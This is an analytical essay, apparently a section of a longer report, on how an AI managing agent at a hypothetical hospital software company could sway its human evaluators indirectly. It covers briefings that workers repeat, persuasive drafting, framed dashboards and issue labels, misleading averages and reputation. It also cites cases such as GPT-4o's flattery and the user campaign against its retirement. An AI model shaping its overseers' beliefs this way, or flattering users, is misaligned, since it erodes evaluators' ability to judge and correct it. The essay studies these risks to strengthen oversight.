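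A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here, it is the probability of the evidence if the software is sound, divided by its probability if the software is not. Suppose the agent tells all twelve engineers that the release is ready, and that this briefing has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 because the agent gives such briefings somewhat more often when releases really are ready. Each engineer then repeats the briefing to the same evaluator, who began with even odds. If the engineers have added nothing of their own, their twelve reports together provide one piece of evidence, and the evaluator's odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

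An evaluator who treats the workers as twelve independent witnesses multiplies her odds by 1.5 twelve times, which takes her from even odds to about 130 to 1, or 99%. Starting out sceptical does not help much. An evaluator who began at 10% should rise to 14%, but counting the same evidence twelve times would take her to about 94%.

The engineers will usually have added some evidence of their own. Suppose each has also tried out a different part of the software, and each trial has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Starting from even odds, the correct odds are then 1.5 × 1.1¹², or about 4.7 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. So it would also be a mistake to ignore the engineers because they attended the same briefing.

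None of this conflicts with the data processing inequality, which limits how much evaluators can learn but not how confident they can become. Twelve repetitions contain no more information about the software than the briefing did.

*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) tested the idea on groups of four people. Each person received a private, noisy clue to a hidden number, and the group then exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds along a network everyone could see. Participants were paid for accuracy. In one network, the first person spoke to all three others and listened to only one. If people average what they hear, the four clues should end up with weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, although all four were equally good. With practice, the participants came close to those weights.

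The fourth person spoke to only two others, as the third person did, but one of those two was the first person, whom everybody heard. This helps explain the 36%. By the same logic, an engineer who never meets the evaluators can influence them considerably if the talkative engineers listen to her, and a manager whom all the engineers listen to is in an even better position to do so. However, Corazzini and colleagues found in 2012 that the influential people were those who listened to many others, not those who spoke to many. Brandts and colleagues then ran that study's network and again found the pattern that persuasion bias predicts.

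### Do people discount repeated testimony?

The cleanest evidence comes from *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019). Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated a hidden number from four computer signals of equal quality. One group saw the signals directly, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other group saw the first signal, 12, and then its average with each of the others (10.5, 11 and 6). Both sets contain the same information, and the best estimate from either is 7.75. Averaging the second set gives 9.88 because the 12 is counted several times. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

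Enke and Zimmermann score double counting from 0, for someone who fully corrects for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignores it. The median score was 0.68 for people who received overlapping messages and 0.05 for people who didn't. Most participants scored near one end or the other, so a panel of three evaluators might contain nobody who double-counts, or three people who do.

Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the problem but did not change the bias. The bias disappeared when the researchers cut the problem down to two messages, and it returned when they raised the number of messages again without making the arithmetic harder. Some participants worked through overlapping and separate messages in turn, with instructions to notice which kind they had, and most of them then answered correctly. So people can do the arithmetic but have trouble noticing that it is needed.

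Evaluators may not learn from experience to avoid double-counting either. In the example above, the hidden number was 10, so people who double-counted happened to do better than people who reasoned correctly. Enke and Zimmermann found that participants learned little even in a separate trading experiment where they saw the true value after every round. Evaluators who give four verdicts a year, and may never find out whether a rejected release was sound, get much less feedback.

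Numbers from computers are quite different from an engineer's opinion over lunch. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used written arguments instead. Participants read one article predicting that Japan's economy would not keep improving, and either one or four articles predicting that it would. Four articles citing four different experts raised confidence by 15 points out of 100 compared with a single article. Four articles all citing the same expert raised it by 13 points, and the two-point difference was not statistically significant. Most participants could say afterwards which experts the articles had cited, so they had not overlooked the repetition.

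These readers could reasonably take four journalists choosing the same expert as a sign that the expert is good, because journalists check their sources. An evaluator could reason the same way, since an engineer who repeats the agent's briefing has at least not found it absurd. To remove this justification, Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with essays by students, who lacked the expertise to check anything. The gap between one source and four was still only one point.

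People did discount shared sources when the claim was about something a person could directly perceive, such as an event they had witnessed. Evaluators may therefore do the same with reports like "I watched it double-book a nurse". They would presumably be worse at discounting "the release is in good shape", which sounds like each engineer's own judgement but may have come from the agent.

One engineer who repeats a claim might influence an evaluator as much as several engineers would. In *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012) showed people a video of a crime, followed by misleading reports from one or three eyewitnesses. The effect of the reports depended on how often a claim was repeated, not on how many witnesses made it.

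More recent experiments found a limit to the effect of repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, people read up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Over the first few posts, citing one expert repeatedly was about as persuasive as citing a different expert each time. After that, more posts citing the same expert added nothing, while new experts continued to raise confidence. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave a similar result. The evaluator who multiplies by 1.5 twelve times is therefore a worst case, and a real evaluator's confidence would probably stop rising well before the twelfth engineer.

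People also differ here, much as Enke and Zimmermann's students did. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister and colleagues (2025) had 78 American adults judge 60 claims each, and most were insensitive to whether a consensus came from shared sources. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% consistently favoured a consensus from independent sources.

People can prefer independent sources without giving them more weight. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked people to judge whether a warehouse fire was arson. After reading one investigator's report, they could choose to consult a second investigator who had seen that report or one who had not. Most preferred the one who had not. Everyone then read both further reports, and the independent one did not change their belief any more than the other. They had to judge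 the later of these two reports while imagining they had not read the earlier one, which may have blurred the difference. An evaluator might similarly insist on interviewing engineers separately and then add up their answers as if separate interviews had made the answers independent.

Evaluators who judge one system for months have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They can run tests, and they can ask an engineer how she knows something, which no participant could do. But the overlap was easier for the participants to see. Articles named their expert, and the students in Bonn had to pass a quiz on exactly how the messages overlapped. An engineer talking at lunch doesn't cite the agent's briefing, and may not remember that her opinion came from it. My guess is that this second difference is larger, but no study settles it.

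### Numbers and likeness

More workers can make evaluators better informed or merely more confident, depending on how alike the workers' information is. Suppose each engineer's estimate of the software's quality is off by a similar amount on average, and write ρ for the correlation between any two engineers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then n engineers' estimates are together as informative as those of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent engineers. Twelve engineers are equivalent to twelve independent ones if ρ is 0, fewer than four if ρ is 0.2, and fewer than two if ρ is 0.5. At 0.5, the equivalent number stays below two however many engineers the company adds.

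An evaluator who counts each engineer's opinion separately misses this. If her own test gives 0.5 and twelve engineers each say 0.9, weighting all thirteen figures equally gives an estimate of 0.87. Counting the engineers together as one opinion, with the same weight as her test, gives 0.70. In the earlier model, counting them separately makes b twelve times as large as g.

Hearing from more people still has benefits. In *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling* (2022), participants who saw one another's judgements became both more biased and more accurate than people who judged alone. The researchers then adjusted which judgements participants saw, using an algorithm that had no access to the right answers. This reduced the added bias and kept the gain in accuracy. The result suggests that an evaluator may do better to change which engineers she hears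 from than to hear from fewer. However, the algorithm was tested on simple judgements in an experiment and would need adapting for office conversation.

The agent has a good deal of control over ρ. It can let twelve engineers examine different parts of the software and form their own opinions, or it can brief them all together on what to think of the release. A single briefing is quicker, so an agent with no interest in influencing its evaluators would often choose it too.

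## What do workers pass on in conversation and in shared documents?

A claim can lose its source, evidence and hedges on its way from the agent to an evaluator, even if nobody lies or is unusually careless. Suppose the agent briefs the hospital software engineers on Monday about the fault that double-books nurses whose shifts run past midnight. On Thursday, one of them, who works on a different part of the product, has lunch with an evaluator.

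| Stage | The claim | What has dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's briefing, Monday | The new code handled last month's rosters from two hospitals with no double-bookings, so the midnight fault looks fixed. | Nothing |
| Engineer's memory, Tuesday | The midnight fault looks fixed. | The two hospitals and the single month |
| Engineer's remark, Thursday | We've fixed the midnight fault. | The agent, and the word "looks" |
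| Evaluator's notes, Thursday | Engineers confirm that the midnight fault is fixed. | That one engineer mentioned it in passing |

The engineer's "we" probably does the most damage. She means the team, but the evaluator may think she worked on the repair or at least watched somebody test it. The evaluator's "confirm" then implies a check that the engineer never made.

The lost details matter because the original evidence was weak. Suppose the unrepaired fault double-books a nurse on one overnight shift in 2,000, and the two hospitals had 600 overnight shifts that month. Even if the new code repaired nothing, the agent would have found no double-bookings 74% of the time. A clean result should raise someone's confidence that the fault is fixed only from 50% to 57%. The engineers could have worked this out on Monday by looking up the rosters, but the evaluator can't on Thursday because she doesn't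 know the claim is based on them.

The evaluator could ask the engineer how she knows. If the answer is "it was in Monday's briefing", the evaluator can find the test results. But people rarely ask each other for sources over lunch, and asking helps only if the engineer still remembers where she heard it.

Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues proposed in 1944 that ideas pass from the mass media to "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this theory, called the two-step flow of communication, in 1955. It implies that a person who never reads a newspaper can still hold opinions that came from one. In much the same way, an evaluator who never reads the agent's messages can pick up the agent's views from the workers.

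Opinion leaders add their own interpretation to the content they pass on, which can improve it. For example, an engineer who knows that the two hospitals run few night shifts can say so. But voters hear from rival newspapers and opinion leaders, whereas all twelve engineers hear from the same manager. Researchers also found it hard to measure how much opinion leaders influence others, and later versions of the theory allow for more than two steps. The theory therefore describes how the agent's claims could reach the evaluators, but doesn't estimate how much those claims would affect them.

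### How far can an AI system move a worker?

Recent research has produced good measurements of an AI's direct influence on a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and others, asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the proposal by text with a human or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated.

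Relative to that group, people who talked to ordinary members of the public moved 4.7 points towards the proposal, and those who talked to elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved 8.3 points. People who talked to AI systems moved about 13 points, 4.6 more than those who talked to the debaters. Among participants who began opposed, 48% were in favour after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity, so the effect extends beyond questionnaires.

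The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI systems' averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. They conclude that AI's advantage comes from supplying more information, faster.

This is a little awkward for a managing agent, since supplying information is a large part of its job. An agent that explains its reasons fully, as a good manager should, may be persuasive as a result, whether or not it aims to be. A company could cap the length of the agent's messages, but engineers would then know less about why they were doing things, and the agent would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

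An engineer's situation differs from the participants' in several ways. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, and few participants could check the claims, whereas an engineer can read the code. AI's advantage over humans was smaller, though still substantial, among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). But participants had only one conversation with a stranger, and an engineer may take direction from the agent for a year.

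The study did not track persuaded people's later conversations, so it gives no estimate of how much influence passes from worker to evaluator. The earlier model of the evaluators' opinion can suggest how large the effect might be. If the agent raises every engineer's confidence in a release by 13 points, and the evaluators give equal weight to the engineers' talk and their own tests, the evaluators' confidence eventually rises by 6.5 points. If the tests have five times the weight of the talk, it rises by about 2. This assumes that the engineers say what they believe. It also assumes that a shift in political opinion is a fair guide to a shift in confidence about software, which is doubtful.

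### Praise from somebody else

Praise for the agent may work better coming from an engineer than from the agent itself. People need others to know they are competent, but saying so themselves makes them less likeable. Rigoglioso (2006) describes three experiments in which Jeffrey Pfeffer of Stanford, Christina Fong and colleagues studied whether an intermediary solves this problem.

In one experiment, students read an interview with a candidate for director of student affairs. Half read a version in which the candidate answered the questions, and the others read the same answers from a recruiter he had hired. The students who read the recruiter's version rated the candidate as more likeable and more competent, and recommended a higher salary. They were also more willing to do unpaid work for him. In another experiment, participants played a publisher negotiating with an author already known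 to be successful, and they liked the author better when a literary agent spoke for him. In the last experiment, which used video, the result held even when the author sat visibly beside the agent who was praising him.

Participants knew that the intermediary was working for the person being praised, but they still did not fully discount the praise. An engineer looks more independent than a hired recruiter because the company, not the AI agent, pays her, though she is not entirely disinterested, since the agent sets her tasks and reviews her code. Barring the agent from contacting evaluators therefore removes its self-praise, which people already distrust, but leaves praise from its workers, which people accept more easily.

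How much this would change a verdict is unclear. Pfeffer's participants judged fictional people from transcripts and short clips, and had nothing to test. Evaluators who can run the software should need impressions less. Liking probably has more effect on a decision such as whether to trust the agent with hospital updates, because that decision is partly about situations that have not yet come up.

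### When honest workers are wrong

Engineers can also be wrong about their own experience. If evaluators ask them whether the agent makes the team faster, their answers may be mistaken, even though asking them seems sensible because they do the work.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tested this sort of judgement in a spring 2025 trial. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the method. Sixteen experienced developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists on established open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed that it had made them 20% more productive.

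In a progress report, METR calls the finding a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, so it is poor evidence about whether current tools slow people down. It also concerned AI used as a tool, not as a manager. The participants' mistake seems more likely to carry over. They had just finished the work, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. Averaging their answers would not have helped, because most of them erred in the same direction. The twelve engineers could share an error like this even if the agent never briefed them on the subject.

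METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it had trouble measuring time spent on a task when developers ran several AI agents at once. A company that tried to measure its managing agent by taking it away from half of its engineers might have similar problems.

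A more recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot can't show how either model compares with no AI. But evaluators could compare managers in the same way, by giving two teams the same task under different managers. That would be expensive, but the result would not depend on how fast people felt they were working.

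Companies often rely on asking staff instead. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited a survey of how its employees used the model. In a review that May, METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

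The review also found an error in Anthropic's summary, which had counted one missing answer as a negative. If nine of ten employees answer "no" and the tenth leaves the question blank, "all ten said no" is false, even though no employee said anything untrue. The survey was not public, as METR notes in its updated review, so outside readers had only the summary.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

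A larger discrepancy appeared that autumn. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a few months before. Yet since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on benchmarks at only about 1.9 times their previous rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

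Anthropic had also reported earlier in the year that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that this does not mean 8 times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

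| Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 12 times | Employees' estimates of their own productivity with the strongest model | The same people working without AI |
| 8 times | Code merged per day | 2021–2024 |
| About 1.9 times | Rate of improvement in the models' benchmark scores | The rate before October 2025 |

All three figures could be correct. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code, and the rest waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and changes nothing else, she gets through 1.85 times as much work. If coding takes up three quarters of her week, she gets through 3.2 times as much. (These shares are invented, and the closeness of 1.85 to 1.9 is a coincidence.) When someone asks how much more productive she is, she may well think of the coding. She may also count work that does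 little for the next model and that she wouldn't have done if it had taken her a day.

Even her total output does not translate directly into a benchmark score. Twice as much research need not improve a model twice as fast, because experiments need computing power and later discoveries may be harder to make. The 12 is also relative to working without AI, whereas the pace before October 2025 already included some help from the AI that staff were using.

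METR gave the self-reports little weight. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it considered the informal Slack polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into answering them and an individual's gain is not the same as acceleration of the whole company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's conclusion that the interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress but "challenging to interpret". Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

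The benchmark figure also has weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Readers also cannot fully examine METR's reasoning, because the public version of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic had the right to redact. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who could see all of the evidence, wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

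An evaluator who chats with a few employees will hear the figure of 12 long before she sees anything like the 1.9. If she then writes that research is going 12 times as fast, her statement will be false even though the employees answered honestly. Press reports already describe the figure slightly differently. The Indian Express gives 12 as the average among people using the strongest model, while Infobae writes that staff reported working "up to" 12 times faster. Someone who read only one of the articles would not know there was anything to check.

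### What documents put in front of an evaluator

Written documents preserve wording better than conversation does, but whoever organises them influences what evaluators look at. The agent can do this without writing to an evaluator, by telling the engineers what to record and how. In research on news media, agenda-setting is the related idea that journalists influence which issues people consider important by choosing which ones to cover.

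The hospital software company's evaluators might use five kinds of document:

- **Status reports.** Engineers follow the agent's template, which asks for completed work first and open risks last. An evaluator who is short of time reads the top half.
- **Meeting summaries.** Two engineers argue for delaying the release, and the summary records that the team discussed timing and agreed to ship in June.
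- **Dashboards.** The agent proposes that fewer than five open faults should show as green. The evaluators see green and move on to something else.
- **Test plans.** Engineers test the cases on the plan. If nobody lists a shift that crosses midnight when the clocks change, the release can pass every test and still fail on that night.
- **Issue labels.** An engineer can file a double-booked nurse under "patient safety" or under "roster data mismatch". Both may be accurate.

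Suppose there are 400 open issues, of which 18 are labeled "patient safety". An evaluator reads those 18 and a random 20 of the other 382. If six reports of double-booked nurses are under "patient safety", she will read them all. If all six are under "roster data mismatch", she has a 28% chance of reading at least one. The agent may have suggested "roster data mismatch" because mismatched data was the cause, and that label would send the reports to the right engineer.

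Tests can mislead in a similar way. After its 2025 trial, METR had an AI agent attempt a small set of the trial's software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. The test results would have looked excellent on a dashboard, so an evaluator who relied on it would have had no particular reason to ask for a manual review.

Wording matters most when a figure is close to a threshold. According to the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated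 from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence could be true and still mislead readers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

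The company was describing itself to the public, so this is evidence about wording, not about managing agents. METR could spot the difference because it had seen both versions, but the hospital company's evaluators may see only the final draft of a fault report, after the agent has suggested changing "fails on some overnight shifts" to "works on nearly all shifts".

### Writing with an AI assistant

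An engineer who accepts such a suggestion may come to believe it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Everyone then took a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts. The assistant shifted the opinions people expressed both in their posts and in the survey.

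An agent that helps an engineer write her fault report could influence the evaluators twice, once through the report and again when she describes the fault in her own words. The two accounts would agree, and an evaluator might take this as confirmation, which is a form of the double counting described earlier.

The experiment used a language model of the GPT-3 generation and a topic on which many people have only loose opinions. An engineer who has spent two days on a fault would probably reject a suggestion that contradicted what she saw, but she might accept a milder adjective. Hackenburg and colleagues found that much newer models were highly persuasive in open argument, where participants could see that someone was making a case. Accepting a suggested sentence ending is a different process, so their result does not show whether newer writing assistants shift opinions more than the 2023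 one did.

One low-effort precaution is to have engineers record, for each important claim, whether they ran the test, watched it, read about it or heard about it in a briefing. In Monday's example, the evaluator would have known to look for the rosters if the claim had been marked "heard in briefing". Engineers would also need to mark text that the agent had drafted, but they may stop noticing which text that is.

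### An average that hides the longest waits

Noting the source does not help when the number is right and the problem lies in the choice of number. Suppose the hospital software also finds replacements when a nurse calls in sick, and the evaluators want to know how long wards wait for one. The agent tells an engineer to put the average wait on the dashboard. Its latest release speeds up ordinary requests by offering each shift to the most easily available nurses first. Specialist wards at night, which can't use most of those nurses, now wait longer. With invented figures for 1,000 requests a month:

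| | Before the release | After the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950 ordinary requests | 30 minutes each | 20 minutes each |
| 50 specialist night requests | 120 minutes each | 240 minutes each |
| Average of all 1,000 | 34.5 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Median | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Requests that took over three hours | 0 | 50 |

The average has fallen by a tenth, while the longest waits have doubled to four hours. The specialist wards' waits could have risen to 310 minutes (more than five hours) before the average returned to its old level. The median is even less useful here, because it would stay at 20 minutes no matter how long those waits were.

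An evaluator who distrusts the dashboard can recalculate the average from the company's records and will find it correct. If she asks the engineers, they will tell her that waits are down, which is what they have seen on the dashboard every morning. The agent may not have intended any of this, since averages are familiar and easy to compute, and a human manager might well have chosen the same one.

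To find the problem, evaluators have to ask for something that nobody chose to report, such as the number of waits over three hours or the full list of waits by ward. It would help to name these measures before the release, when nobody yet knew which ones would look good. The evaluators would still need to know that a scheduling system is likely to fail in specialist wards at night, and the nurses and engineers are best placed to tell them.

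## How do reputation and workplace norms shape a verdict?

Two evaluators can watch an agent fail the same test and reach different verdicts because they began with different opinions of the agent. An agent's reputation here is what an evaluator believes about it before seeing any evidence herself. Suppose an unsafe agent is four times as likely as a safe one to fail a certain test. After a failure, an evaluator who was 50% confident that the agent was safe should be 20% confident, while one who was 90% confident should still be 69% confident.

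For an evaluator who is 50% confident that the agent is safe, the odds of safety are 1 to 1, and the failure cuts them to 1 to 4. For one who is 90% confident, the odds are 9 to 1, and the failure cuts them to 9 to 4. Neither evaluator has reasoned badly, but the more confident one would need a second, independent failure before she thought the agent more likely to be unsafe than safe.

A good reputation can also lead an evaluator to skip a test. Suppose the evaluators widen the agent's authority whenever they are more than 60% confident in it. The evaluator who starts at 90% would stay above 60% even if the agent failed, so the test can't change her decision. If she is busy, she can sensibly skip it, but then nobody finds out whether the agent would have failed.

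### When is a reputation earned?

Whether the evaluators should start at 90% depends on where the figure came from. If hospitals have used the agent's last eight releases and reported few serious faults, the evaluators should start out confident, and ignoring that record would make their verdict worse. If the 90% comes from engineers repeating the agent's briefings, it is leakage. Most reputations come from both sources.

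Even an earned reputation misleads an evaluator who counts the evidence behind it twice. Suppose the hospitals' fault records justify odds of 9 to 1, and the agent's reputation rests entirely on those records. The evaluator starts out 90% confident because of the reputation. She then reads the records, mistakes them for new evidence and multiplies her odds by nine, which brings them to 81 to 1, or about 99%. A failed test then lowers her confidence only to 95%.

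### Halo effects

People tend to assume that someone known for one good quality has others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 after studying army officers' ratings of their men. The ratings for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. An officer who admired a soldier in one respect apparently rated him higher in the others too.

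In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a college instructor who had a foreign accent. He acted warmly in one version and coldly in another. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students did not realize that their liking for him had affected these judgements.

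Halo effects are harder to establish in ordinary performance ratings because good qualities often go together. A careful engineer may be both punctual and accurate, and her manager may be right to give her high marks for both. Nisbett and Wilson avoided this difficulty by using the same man in both films. The hospital company's evaluators have no such comparison. If the agent gives unusually clear instructions, the evaluators may also rate it highly for handling hospital updates safely. Clear instructions are some evidence of competence, but very weak evidence of what the agent would do with more authority.

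### Workers with something to lose

Engineers may also have a personal interest in the agent's reputation. If the agent recommends bonuses or considers who wants Fridays off, a new manager might be worse for them. Even an engineer who gets no such benefits has learned the agent's habits and would have to learn a new manager's. An engineer may instead want the agent's reputation to suffer, for example if she expects to lose her job when the agent is given wider authority. Andon Labs guarantees the pay of the staff Luna manages, which removes one reason for them to care about Luna's reputation, though Luna can still change their schedules.

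An interested witness is not useless. Suppose a disinterested engineer praises 90% of sound releases and 30% of unsound ones, and criticizes the others. An engineer who gets a bonus for each release praises 99% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. With these invented numbers, an evaluator who begins at 50% should move as follows:

| Who speaks | Confidence after praise | Confidence after criticism |
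| --- | --- | --- |
| Disinterested engineer | 75% | 13% |
| Engineer with a bonus at stake | 55% | 5% |

Praise from the engineer with the bonus is weak evidence, but her criticism is stronger evidence than her colleague's because she rarely criticizes a sound release. An evaluator who doesn't know about the bonus will become 75% confident that the release is sound, when the praise justifies only 55%. Comfort is harder to discover than a bonus, and an engineer may not realize that it affects what she says.

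### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users' attachment to OpenAI's GPT-4o reached the people deciding whether to keep the model. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, and according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, who protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, recounts that one student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

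OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, reversing its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced for the second time that it would retire GPT-4o, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It*, some users objected that the figure was low because OpenAI had made a newer model the default and put GPT-4o behind a paywall. This time OpenAI went ahead, on 13 February, but let business and education customers keep the model inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

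The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after OpenAI took the model down. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that on 7 October a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as an archive. Developers could still use several versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but the company planned to withdraw the oldest on 23 October.

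Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also argued about whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had made the decision reasonably.

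A company deciding whether to withdraw a product should consider how much the withdrawal would distress users. But users' attachment to the model is much less useful as evidence of whether it was sound, and may even have had the same cause as one of its defects. OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because its answers were overly flattering. Altman said some users were attached to the model because nobody had ever supported them before. If a system flatters people, they may defend it because of that flattery, which an evaluator ought to mark down.

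None of this shows that GPT-4o sought the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A model can have this effect without planning to, because people tend to defend what they like. If training had favoured the answers users enjoyed, the effect would be trained influence.

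The comparison with a managing agent is loose because ChatGPT's users were customers, not workers taking direction, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to them. They also campaigned in public, so the company knew who wanted what. The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, but Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. A worker's enthusiasm could likewise put an evaluator off.

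### How routines change what counts as a defect

The agent's reputation is what people think of the agent, whereas norms are what they regard as ordinary at work. An agent that sets routines can change norms without changing anyone's opinion of it. Suppose the hospital software is meant to publish each ward's roster by noon, and at first the engineers treat every late roster as a fault. Small delays keep interrupting them, so the agent tells them to record only rosters more than an hour late. The engineers then stop treating a roster published at 12:50 as a fault.

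The agent then asks the wards' clerks to chase late rosters, which saves the engineers time. Each clerk sees only one ward's delays, and nobody sees them all. When an evaluator asks an engineer how often rosters are late, he laughs and says they are always a bit late. She feels she has asked something everybody else already knew, and she may hesitate to ask about the next thing. Each of these routines is defensible, and an influence-limited agent might well choose them because they get more work done.

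Standards can also slip if people compare each release only with the one before. Suppose the team accepts any release that raises the number of late rosters by no more than 10%. If 5 rosters in 1,000 are late at first and every release adds the full 10%, nearly 16 in 1,000 will be late after twelve releases, about three times the original rate, even though every release passed. An evaluator who compared each release with the original figure would quickly notice the increase.

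### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven aboard. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she used NASA's records and interviews to trace how engineers had dealt with damaged seals in the years before.

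The design did not allow for any damage to the seals. When engineers found some after an early flight, they investigated, concluded that the remaining safety margin was large enough, and let the shuttle fly again. It returned safely, so they came to expect that amount of damage and judged later, worse damage against this new standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On her account, the people involved mostly followed their organization's rules, and the process did not require secrecy or bad intentions.

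Critics think this excuses NASA's managers too easily, since they were under pressure to keep to a launch schedule and may have knowingly taken a risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against it, so not everyone had come to see the danger as normal. A history that starts from a disaster can't show how often organizations relax a standard without harm, or relax one because it was too strict.

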